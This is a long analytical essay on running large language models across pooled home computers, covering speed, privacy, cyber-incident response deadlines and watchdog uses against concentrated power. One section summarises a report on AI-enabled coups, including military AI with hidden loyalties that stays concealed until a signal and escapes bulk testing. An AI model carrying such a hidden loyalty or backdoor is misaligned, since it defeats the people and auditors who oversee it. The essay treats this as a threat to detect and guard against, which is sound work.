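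Most home routers block unexpected incoming connections, and Shard needed machines that could accept them directly. Mesh LLM already avoids this problem with the iroh networking library. Long prompts are harder to handle. At 24 kilobytes per token, a 10,000-token prompt is about 240 megabytes, which takes about 20 seconds to cross each 100-megabit link, although the transfers can largely overlap. Other users' tokens can get stuck behind it. *Distributed LLM Serving on Consumer-Grade GPUs by Reconciling Computation and Communication* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced delays by up to 46 percent by sending long prompts in small pieces so that other traffic can pass between them.

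A chain also stops when any machine in it stops. If each machine has a 1 percent chance of leaving during an answer, a chain of seven breaks about 7 percent of the time. Shard had no protection against this when tested. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine, so a replacement that holds the same layers can rebuild the lost cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model on four GPUs, for texts of 1,024 tokens. When one message in a thousand failed, their method generated 7.8 tokens a second, compared with 0.5 when starting again after each failure. Without failures, it was about a third slower than the ordinary method. Recovery also needs a second machine for every block of layers, which could double the size of the pool.

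It is also unclear how fast Shard would be on text that is hard to draft, since leyten gives only one speed for each set-up. SourcePulse's project-tracking page, *shard by leyten*, later listed the project as inactive, with the same speeds. Mesh LLM's developers have since worked on the same model. In July 2026 i386, who wrote its splitting software, reported about 10 tokens a second in *Mesh LLM*, a discussion started by tionis. The test used two powerful Macs in a home lab, with simulated delays of 5 milliseconds and most of the weights cut to two bits each. According to i386, splitting works quite well between machines in the same metropolitan area but isn't very fast over global distances. Mesh LLM excludes any machine with a delay of more than 80 milliseconds from a split.

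### Many requests at once

When a divided model handles a single request, its machines are idle most of the time. In the example with four machines, each one computes for 12.5 milliseconds per token and waits for the other 187.5, when it could be working on other people's requests. With 16 requests spaced evenly around the loop, every machine would always be busy, and the pool would produce 80 tokens a second in total, though each user would still get only 5. Batching can raise the total further, as long as the machines have enough memory for the extra caches.

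Borzunov and colleagues measured this effect with BLOOM on ten machines that had fast links. One user got 1.65 tokens a second, while ten users at once got 1.17 each, or 11.7 in total. With slower links and a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, ten users got only 0.34 each. Total output also rose with more requests on the four desktop computers with direct cables, from about 20 tokens a second for one request to between 50 and 63 for eight.

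Splitting a model across computers suits a pool with many hard but independent tasks. SYNTHETIC-2, in which some contributors jointly ran copies of DeepSeek-R1, was such a job. A single agent run or proof attempt would leave most of the pool idle.

Bandwidth matters more when there are many requests, and drafting can then reduce total output. In BloomBee's tests, each trip carried 416 kilobytes for 32 requests. Adding eight drafted tokens to each request would raise that to about 3.7 megabytes, which takes 300 milliseconds to send over a 100-megabit link. Chen and colleagues reduced the load by dropping the least likely drafts early. With that change, drafting raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens a second on data-centre links, but lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 megabits a second. BloomBee switches drafting off when the links are too slow. A pool may therefore have to choose between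 answering one person quickly and serving many people at a good total rate.

### What the other machines can read

Splitting the model across Shard's chain of machines doesn't keep the user's text secret, because each machine has to decrypt the numbers it works on. The first machine can easily recover the text because the table that turns tokens into numbers is part of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's table and use it in reverse to turn the numbers back into tokens.

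Further along the chain, a token's numbers also reflect the words before it, so a simple lookup no longer works. But a dishonest owner can download the earlier layers too, run each possible next word through them, and keep the one whose numbers match. This could take a lot of computing, though trying the words a language model predicts first would shorten the search.

leyten acknowledges that a malicious machine can recover some of a user's tokens, and calls this the project's number-one open problem. The plan is to keep the layers that reveal the most on trusted machines, which requires trusted people with suitable GPUs. A dishonest machine could also alter the numbers to change the answer. Fingerprints like those in INTELLECT-2 could expose this, but the validator would have to run the large model itself, and the pool divided the model because no single machine could hold it. i386 said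 that Mesh LLM has no good answer yet to either problem, and advised anyone concerned to set up a private group of people they trust.

Darkbloom tries to protect requests even from the owner of the machine that runs them. Only the chosen Mac can decrypt a request, using a key inside Apple's secure hardware, and Darkbloom's software blocks attempts to inspect the model's memory while it runs. The protection therefore depends on the security of both Apple's system and Darkbloom's software. A model split across several machines would need this protection on every one, and ordinary gaming PCs have no equivalent of Apple's tightly controlled hardware.

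## Answering before a deadline: defence during an intrusion

A speed of 5 or even 30 tokens a second may be far too slow for defending a computer network against an intruder who has just got in, though it is good enough for a proof that isn't needed until next week. Intruders usually start on one machine and then use stolen accounts to reach others, which security specialists call lateral movement. A defender who disconnects the first machine soon enough may lose only that machine. The defender therefore needs low latency, while a pool of computers mainly offers throughput.

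### How quickly intruders spread

Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first entry to the first lateral movement. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Its competitor ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). Both companies sell protection against fast attacks, so they benefit from alarming figures, but their averages are close to each other.

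The closest official figure is for data theft, which usually comes later in an intrusion. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory that the two US agencies and their partners updated in November 2025, describes Akira, a group that encrypts its victims' files and demands money. Akira had taken in about $244 million by late September 2025. In some incidents, it had copied data out of the network just over two hours after getting in.

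Other intruders work more slowly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intruder had been in the network for 14 days before anyone noticed, and for espionage the median was 122 days. But criminals who break in and pass their access to a second group now do so in a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, because they often install the second group's tools during the break-in. A defender who sees a minor alert can't tell at first which kind of intruder caused it, so half an hour is a reasonable deadline to plan for.

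### Where the response time goes

If the defender uses an AI agent, the response includes waiting for a free machine, reading the logs, reasoning about them, calling tools (for example, to look up an account or disconnect a computer) and getting a person's approval.

The work of reading event records can be split across computers. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a set of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory with about 1.65 billion events from 17,684 computers over 58 days, or roughly 330 events a second. Half an hour of records holds about 590,000 events, or 30 million tokens at 50 tokens per event. If a simple filter removes four-fifths of them, a graphics card that reads 5,000 tokens a second needs 20 minutes to read the rest, and a hundred such cards need 12 seconds.

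Reasoning is serial work, so extra machines don't shorten it. Take 100,000 tokens as a round figure for a long investigation:

| Speed | Time to write 100,000 tokens | Tokens written in 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens a second | 5.6 hours | 8,700 |
| 50 tokens a second | 33 minutes | 87,000 |
| 500 tokens a second | 3.3 minutes | 870,000 |

How long tool calls take depends mostly on the defender's own systems. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) measured an AI system that investigates anyone who touches decoy files in cloud storage. The system delivered its report four to five minutes after the first logged event. The log entry took about 25 seconds to arrive, and the system then waited at least another 100 seconds to collect more events from the same session. More computers would not make those events happen sooner. A shorter wait would give an earlier report, but the system would be more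 likely to miss the connection between an intruder's actions. It scored 1.0 for reconstructing events when the intruder only listed files, but 0.5 in a test where the intruder listed the files, paused for 20 minutes and then fetched some.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time, and that carrying out a defensive action may take several minutes more. In its tests, even the slowest model analysed five minutes of activity in less than two minutes.

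The next table puts the stages together. The times are in minutes, and those for waiting, tools and approval are assumptions.

| Stage | One machine | 100 machines | 100 machines, with reasoning on a chip ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a free machine | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading 6 million tokens of logs | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning for 100,000 tokens | 33.3 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 tool calls of 15 seconds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
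| Human approval | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 73.3 | 48.5 | 18.5 |

More machines shorten only the first two stages, which make up about a third of the total. By Amdahl's law, a pool of any size could respond at most about 1.5 times as fast as the single machine. The fast chip brings the total below the average breakout time. An easier investigation, needing only 10,000 tokens of reasoning, would also finish within that time, taking the same 18.5 minutes on the ordinary machines.

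### Using spare machines at each step

A pool can still improve the decisions. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) treats a response as a sequence of actions, each chosen according to how far the recovery has progressed. At every step, the model generates several candidate actions, and the method picks the one least likely to be a hallucination (a plausible but wrong output). Different machines could generate the candidates at the same time, but the next step has to wait for the result of the chosen action.

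Better choices can reduce the number of steps. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) measures recovery time as the number of actions needed, which excludes the time the model takes to choose them. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) simulates the consequences of possible actions before it acts. It recovered 23 percent faster than leading general models, but the paper calls for more realistic time costs in future tests and warns that the simulation can be slow on complex networks. A pool could help, because separate simulations of the same decision are independent.

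In principle, spare machines could also work ahead by preparing for every possible outcome of a step before the result is known. With four possible outcomes per step, one machine could reason about the first step while four others reason about the second, one for each outcome, and so on. Five steps would take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 machines, and all the reasoning would finish in the time of one step. Ten steps would take about 350,000 machines. The method also requires a complete list of outcomes, which is hard to produce for a log search that can return any of thousands of accounts and addresses. It is more practical for approvals, where the agent can prepare for both a yes and a no while it waits.

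### What providers charge for speed

AI companies' prices give some idea of what a faster answer is worth. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50 percent discount on batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the same discount. According to Parameter, Google offers it too, with results taking up to 24 hours.

Faster service costs extra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens at standard speed and $80 in fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. The premium has fallen since February 2026, when an earlier Claude model cost six times the normal price for the same gain in speed, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude*. OpenAI also doubles the price for fast mode, so 100,000 output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $2.50 in a batch, $5 at standard speed and $10 in fast mode. Google's *New ways to balance cost and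 reliability in the Gemini API* presents its premium service mainly as a guarantee of reliability. Parameter puts the surcharge at 75 to 100 percent.

Specialised chips are faster still. In Ultrafast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). At 750 tokens a second, writing 100,000 tokens would take about 2.2 minutes, compared with about 31 minutes at the implied standard speed of roughly 54 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

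These premiums partly reflect costs, since quick answers generally require smaller batches. They give only a lower limit on what speed is worth to buyers. If Claude Fable 5.2 normally writes 50 tokens a second, fast mode could cut the reasoning time from 33 minutes to 13 for an extra $4 in output tokens. A company with Akira in its network would presumably pay thousands of times as much for those 20 minutes.

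A pool of home computers mostly competes with the cheaper end of this market, where customers can already get a 50% discount if they are willing to wait. Anthropic doesn't offer fast mode for batch jobs, and its managed agent sessions get no batch discount because they are "stateful and interactive". Each session builds on its earlier steps and on replies from outside, as does the response to an intrusion.

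The hardware limits the speed, not the use of an open-weight model. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B ran at about 3,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025). At that speed, 100,000 tokens take 33 seconds. The same model would need about 42 minutes on the scattered gaming cards in leyten's test.

### Sorting alerts

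Some urgent work does consist of independent tasks. CrowdStrike's staff and software pick out more than 14 million suspicious events a day for further analysis, which lead to about 36,000 warnings to customers a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). That is about 162 events a second. If a small model needed half a second to judge each one, 81 machines could keep up and judge each event almost at once.

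But the model would have to be very accurate. CrowdStrike sends about 100 warnings a day, while a model that raised a false alarm for only one harmless event in a thousand would produce about 14,000 false alarms a day, and somebody would have to investigate them. A pool could run a second, larger model on whatever the first one flags, which would still be parallel work. However, recognising that three minor alerts come from the same intruder would require a merge step.

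Security logs are also unsuitable for processing on strangers' computers, because they show who works where, which accounts have special privileges and sometimes how to get in. An organisation could use its own office computers instead, but the intruder may already control some of them and could read the defender's plans or alter the results. Disconnecting part of the network would also remove computers from the pool. Organisations that trust one another could lend each other machines outside the affected network, if they had arranged this beforehand.

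A pool has more time to work on slow intrusions. Kutscher describes spies who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, using devices that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. Searching a year of logs for such spies is much like searching the Epstein files, and it can take a weekend. But many organisations delete their logs after 90 days.

### Preparing before an intrusion

Preparation done before an intrusion has no half-hour deadline. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI defenders took 10 to 90 minutes to detect an attack on a segmented network, which is divided into zones with restricted traffic between them. The attackers still compromised nothing, because the segmentation stopped them from spreading. The result suggests that a good layout can make up for a slow response, though this was a test network and a real one may have gaps that nobody knows about. The FBI and CISA recommend similar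 preparations against Akira, including keeping offline backups and regularly testing that they can be restored.

Searching software for flaws is another kind of preparation, and it suits a pool well, but it works only if the repair arrives before the attack. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that attackers linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. Kutscher finds that the first attack comes, on average, seven days before the repair is released.

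A pool can also prepare for intrusions that get through. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, tested strategies on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Compared with leading language models across three attack scenarios, their method cut the time to carry out a recovery by 15.1 percent on average and raised the recovery rate by 33.6 percent. They used the twin to plan responses to particular attacks, but an organisation could also simulate thousands of hypothetical attacks every night, each on a different machine.

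For example, it could write a plan for each of the 17,684 computers in the Los Alamos records, describing what would stop working if that computer were disconnected and where an intruder could go from it. At 10,000 tokens per plan, a graphics card writing 4,000 tokens a second in large batches would need about 12 hours, and twelve cards would need about one hour. Plans for every pair of computers would take the single card more than 12 years. Preparation can therefore cover the likely first moves, but there are soon too many combinations to plan for.

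People can also approve some actions in advance. Managers might let the agent disconnect any laptop on its own but require it to ask before acting on the payroll server. In the earlier example, removing the ten-minute wait for approval would cut the fastest response from 18.5 minutes to 8.5, which is more than further speeding up the reasoning could save.

### Following one intruder

The remaining case is an intrusion that nobody planned for. Suppose the agent finds a strange login on a laptop, looks up the account, and sees that it opened a file server an hour earlier. The agent then has to check what else connected to that server before it can decide what to disconnect. *SENTINEL-RL* argues that choosing a machine to quarantine is practically impossible without analysing the wider network of logins around the machine the intruder has entered. Once the agent disconnects something, the intruder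 may switch to another account, and part of the earlier analysis would then no longer apply.

Other machines can fetch records, compare proposals and simulate consequences at each step, but one process has to take in the results and decide what to do next. That process needs a fast machine, which the defender may not be able to get from a provider at short notice. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists security response as an intended use, but capacity is limited and OpenAI selects the customers. Anthropic sends many cybersecurity questions to less capable models unless the customer has applied for fuller access. To avoid depending on providers' decisions, an organisation could keep an open-weight model on its own fast server, outside the network it protects, and leave the other machines to sort alerts and prepare plans.

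## Which uses of AI against concentrated power can be dispersed

Following an intruder takes one fast machine, but most uses of AI to check a powerful body are less urgent. A reporter who suspects a minister of padding expenses can usually wait a week for a computer to go through the receipts. Newsrooms and volunteers have already tried several such uses, and their experience helps show which would suit a pool. The table sorts nine uses by the six conditions.

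| Use | What can run separately | Conditions that cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Checking public spending | Each politician's receipts | None, if the receipts are public |
| Following legislators | Each hearing | Merging, when linking votes to donations |
| Comparing versions of bills | Each bill, against a list of texts | None |
| Screening contracts | Each supplier's contracts | Merging, when suppliers share a hidden owner |
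| Preparing many legal claims | Each client's claim | Secrecy |
| Fighting one large lawsuit | Document review | Secrecy, and dependence in the argument |
| Planning against an adaptive opponent | Possible replies to the next move | Dependence and secrecy |
| Live negotiation | Rehearsals beforehand | Dependence, secrecy and no time to redo lost work |
| Leading a research race | Experiments within one round | Dependence and model size |

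### Spending, votes, bills and contracts

In 2016 a group of Brazilians built Rosie, a program that checked every expense claim by members of their Congress. According to Sanders and Schneier's *Rewiring Democracy*, Rosie flagged suspicious claims, such as a $2,000 lunch, for a person to audit before the group reported them. HackerNoon reports that four officials processed about 1,500 claims a day by hand, which leaves about 77 seconds for each claim in an eight-hour day.

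This work is better split by politician than by receipt. One deputy claimed for 13 meals on a single day and later repaid 727 reais, but a machine that saw only one of those receipts might have found nothing wrong. Finding such claims was easier than getting anyone to act on them. The authorities did not respond in 80 percent of cases, though some politicians returned money after Rosie's posts embarrassed them. The project is now dormant.

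Its successor, Querido Diário, collects the official gazettes of 469 Brazilian municipalities. After floods in Rio Grande do Sul killed at least 160 people in 2024, reporters from The Intercept used it to establish that the chief inspector of a flood-protection contractor's work had later joined that contractor's leadership. Finding such a connection requires matching a name across records, which is part of the merge step.

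In California, the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a database of what the state's 120 legislators say in public, how they vote and who gives them money. CalMatters (2024) reviewed more than a million votes and found that Democrats, who control the legislature, vote "no" less than 1 percent of the time. Legislators often kill a bill by not voting. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* reports that more than 2,300 bills died without a vote in two years. One of them, a bill on fentanyl, failed after four senators on a committee declined to vote.

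One computer can count a million votes in a few seconds. Transcribing thousands of hours of hearings takes longer, but each hearing can go to a different machine. If a graphics card transcribes speech 20 times as fast as people talk, 5,000 hours of hearings would take one card about ten days and 20 cards about half a day. CalMatters also uses AI to look for anomalies, such as a legislator who changes position around the time of a large donation. Reporters then have to find out whether the donation and the change are connected. Ryan Sabalow, who covers the legislature for CalMatters, told the National Press Foundation that this still takes sources and knowledge of how the legislature works.

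Comparing bills has used the most computing of these projects. To find out how often state legislators copy bills written by lobbyists and other interest groups, USA TODAY, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared more than 2,100 of these model bills with nearly a million real ones. The equivalent of 150 computers ran for months, and the journalists still had to use keywords to reduce the number of comparisons, according to the Center for Public Integrity. USA TODAY's analysis found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model language, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Copy Paste Legislate*. The true number is probably higher, because many groups keep their model bills private.

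A pool could have done this job. With 150 volunteers, each machine would need all the model bills and about 6,700 real ones. At 50 kilobytes per bill, it could download these in less than a minute on a 100-megabit connection. Newer methods need far less computing. If a small model first turned each text into a list of 384 numbers, as the New York Times did with the Epstein files, one graphics card could make all 2.1 billion comparisons in under a second. A program would then have to compare the wording of the closest pairs, because comparing these lists produces many false matches.

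The Peruvian news outlet Ojo Público built FUNES, which calculates a corruption risk score for each of more than 245,000 public contracts. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *FUNES, the corruption-detecting algorithm that ‘never forgets’* (2020), it contributed to many of the outlet's investigations. In 2019 Ojo Público revealed that Peru's main milk supplier had been the only bidder for 90 percent of the contracts it won, for which the government paid over $70 million. A high score is only a reason to look further, because a lone bidder may have bribed someone or may have no competitors.

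Legal claims are also easy to split across computers when each client has a separate case. Sanders and Schneier's earlier essay, *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (2025), reports that lawyers in Brazil use AI to help file cases, and that the number of new cases has grown by nearly 40 percent in five years. It is unclear how much of that growth is due to AI. The courts also use AI to find duplicate filings and group similar cases, and the supreme court's backlog fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 33 years. Claims usually contain private papers, so lawyers would have to pool their own computers instead of using strangers'.

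### Work in which each step depends on the last

Only part of the AI work in a single large lawsuit can easily be split across machines. Many machines can search a million documents for relevant emails, if the law firm controls those machines. The argument is harder to split, because what the lawyers concede on one point limits what they can say on the next, and the other side's reply may force them to change both. If the argument takes a tenth of the total computing time and can't be split, adding machines can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

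Planning against an opponent who adapts is almost entirely serial. A group resisting a government's attempt to close it down might prepare for several ways the government could respond to its next move, but the number of combinations multiplies with every further move, as it did with the intruder. The government might also join the pool and read the plan. Negotiators have the same problems and only minutes to answer, but they can use a pool the week before to rehearse against a thousand simulated versions of the other side.

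In a research race, many machines can run experiments at the same time, but each round's results determine which experiments to run next. Suppose a project needs 40 rounds. If a rival finishes a round every week and a pool of dispersed computers needs two weeks, the pool will be only halfway through when the rival is done, however many experiments it runs in each round. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues for a well-funded research commons outside the big AI companies, but accepts that even a well-funded one would not match their budgets. He hopes that scarcity will lead it to ideas the companies overlook. Finding such ideas is a more realistic aim for a pool than winning a race.

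### Routes to power in Forethought's report

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers how a small group could seize a country with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. The paper identifies three ways AI could weaken that check. Leaders could replace people with AI systems openly loyal to them. Someone could build systems with a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could have much more capable AI than everyone else.

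Forethought describes four routes that use military AI, plus conventional coups and backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on their power. The last column of the table is an assessment of where dispersible work might help.

| Route | How the group gains power | What a pool could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AI obeys one leader, even when the orders are illegal | Read public contracts and rules before the systems enter service |
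| Secret loyalties | Military AI secretly serves someone else, such as the head of an AI company | Test models in bulk, given access to them |
| Hacking | The group disables or takes over many military systems at once | Find flaws beforehand in any public software they use |
| Secret build-up | The group quickly designs and makes its own weapons | Look for unusual purchases, if there are records |
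| Backsliding | A leader wins control of courts, elections and the press | Track votes, spending, appointments and prosecutions |
| Conventional coup | Soldiers or officials use force or the threat of it | Very little once it begins |

Detecting democratic backsliding is the use best suited to dispersed computers, because backsliding takes time and leaves records. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce laws selectively against opponents. Each prosecution might look justified by itself, so the evidence would have to come from comparing many cases. If prosecutors charged 40 of 200 opposition officials with a minor offence, but only 20 of 200 government officials with similar records, the difference would be 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.5, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Volunteers' machines could extract the details from each public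 court file and one computer could do the comparison, though the hard part would be deciding which officials' records are similar.

A pool can do much less about the military routes. For example, bulk testing, which suits dispersed compute, may miss a secret loyalty that the model hides until it receives a signal. Forethought wants auditors to have access to the model's internals and training data, which outsiders rarely get. It also recommends sharing general-purpose AI widely, so that different groups can check one another. Open-weight models help with that, but *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts closed models about six months ahead. Forethought argues that a lead of months could become enormous if AI speeds up its own development.

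All the watchdog uses also depend on somebody acting on the evidence. Rosie's group could shame a deputy who needed votes. A ruler with a loyal AI army and workforce would have less reason to care about being exposed, and Forethought expects that even strikes might no longer work. Dispersed compute therefore seems most useful early, while courts, voters and officials can still remove the person the evidence implicates.

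### When the rival's machines matter

Powerful groups can also split work that divides easily, usually over more machines, so such work doesn't always favour outsiders. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, assuming the system computes as efficiently as the brain. A pool of a few thousand gaming PCs could run far fewer.

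For some uses, a pool of dispersed computers doesn't have to match its opponent's computing power. If a published archive contains a document that proves a minister took a bribe, the pool needs only enough machines to find it, however many the ministry has. For persuasion, relative computing power matters because the two sides' messages compete for people's limited attention.

Suppose a pool has 100 machines, each with an independent 3 percent chance per day of finding the document. The chance that at least one finds it that day is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95 percent. Now suppose the same machines write political messages instead, and each side gets attention in proportion to the number it sends:

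| Rival's machines | Chance that the pool finds the document | Pool's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% |

Finding the document has absolute value, meaning its value doesn't depend on the rival's effort, while the messages have relative value. A research race also has relative value if most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, but a discovery that everyone can use, such as a cheaper medicine, is still valuable to whoever finishes second.

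Few uses are purely of one kind. Buying more computers doesn't help a ministry make a published document harder to recognise, but the ministry can stop publishing, hide the document among a million irrelevant ones, or use AI to write plausible explanations faster than reporters can check them. Searching the records keeps its absolute value only if the rival has little control over them.

More effort on both sides can also change who has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine this for invasions, cyberattacks and missiles. In their simplest model of cyberattacks, a system has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender *D*, measured so that one unit finds one flaw. The two search at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. As long as neither effort exceeds *N*,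 the expected number of useful flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Beyond *N*, extra effort finds nothing more. With 100 flaws, the results are:

| Defender's effort | Useful flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Useful flaws if the attacker makes ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 48 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels, growth on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defender has found nearly every flaw, even a tenfold advantage helps the attacker very little. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants the flaws repaired as one defender, so volunteers and maintainers count together. Their model assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. But repairs can lag far behind discoveries, as they did in Project Glasswing, so the defender would reach the safe end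 of the table much later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe four properties that together are sufficient but not necessary for this pattern. First, at low levels of effort, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defence. Second, with enough effort, the defender can cover every point of attack. Third, fully covering a point stops the attack there. Fourth, the attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and fails only if it is stopped at all of them. They doubt that a defender could ever cover every path a missile might take. Interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to do so. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, ten missiles against ten interceptors means one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand means 100.

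Applying the model to watchdogs suggests that covering all the records is worth far more than covering half. Officials who know which contracts the volunteers read can confine corruption to the others. A pool that reads every contract leaves no such gap, and one that can't read them all can at least choose at random. Persuasion looks more like missile defence, because a rebuttal rarely cancels the original claim completely and the defender never reaches the point of having answered everything.

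These are simple models, and defenders may not use the capacity they have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. In some fields, more capacity may not help the defender enough. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a model that predicts how proteins behave may be unable to find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model. Tools for defence can also help attackers, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting shifts as sometimes unpredictable.

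### Renting or pooling

Most of the watchdog projects don't need a pool while computing is cheap to rent. At 33 cents per million tokens, a typical price for a mid-sized open-weight model, writing a 200-token note on each of 1,500 expense claims a day would cost about 10 cents daily, plus the cost of reading the receipts. A single rented GPU could process even the Epstein files in a few days. If prices keep falling, the case for pooling to save money will weaken.

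Sanders and Schneier's account suggests that Rosie stopped for lack of money and developers, not computers, so donated graphics cards probably would not have kept it going. Open Knowledge Brasil, the nonprofit that took over the project in 2018, gave it $1,400 and some legal and administrative help. The organisation has since shrunk from 15 staff to eight, all part-time. Sanders and Schneier describe much of civic technology as a graveyard of projects that ran out of money or people. Haydée Svab, who runs Open Knowledge Brasil, expects AI coding tools to let fewer developers maintain such software.

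A pool becomes important when someone refuses access. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy, which the company reversed after criticism, that could quietly worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. The policy shows that a provider can change its service without users knowing, though it wasn't aimed at watchdogs. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open.

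Having a copy of the model is often enough to keep using AI without a pool of dispersed computers. A newspaper that loses its account with an AI company can download an open-weight model and rent a GPU elsewhere. It needs a pool only if GPU rental companies also refuse to serve it, perhaps under government pressure. Forethought considers a scenario in which a government brings AI development and computing under a single project. Critics of that government could hardly count on renting GPUs from it.

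Such a government may also be able to block the internet access a pool needs, and its police may be able to identify the volunteers. Organisers would need time to recruit people, test the software and distribute the weights while all this was still allowed. A newsroom might sensibly rent computers for daily work and run a small job on the pool every month, so that the pool is ready if the rental company closes the account.

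### Surveillance and fraud

A program that reads every politician's receipts could, with different instructions, read every citizen's messages. Surveillance can be split up in the same way, with one person or one message per task, and a small model may be good enough for a first pass. Forethought lists expanded surveillance among the powers that governments formally have but lack the staff to use fully. A government with its own data centre doesn't need volunteers' computers for this, and would not want strangers to see whom it was watching. Cheap AI probably changes more for such a government than dispersed compute does.

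Fraudsters have more use for dispersed computers than watchdogs do. Each victim is a separate task, the fraudster loses little when an attempt fails, and a payment shows which attempts succeeded. If one message in 10,000 works, a million messages will find 100 victims. Those victims are worth the same to the fraudster however much computing power others have, just as a document is to the reporter who finds it. Training a model to refuse such work offers limited protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it. *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models and predicts that governments will ban them after the first serious harm. A ban would also affect watchdogs that use open models.

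Volunteer projects have one safeguard that hired or hijacked machines lack, because the owners choose what to run. The work reaches a volunteer's computer in readable form. This is a drawback for a newspaper with secret papers, but it is useful when the records are public, because a volunteer who signed up to check politicians' expenses can see if the job contains a neighbour's private messages and stop running it.
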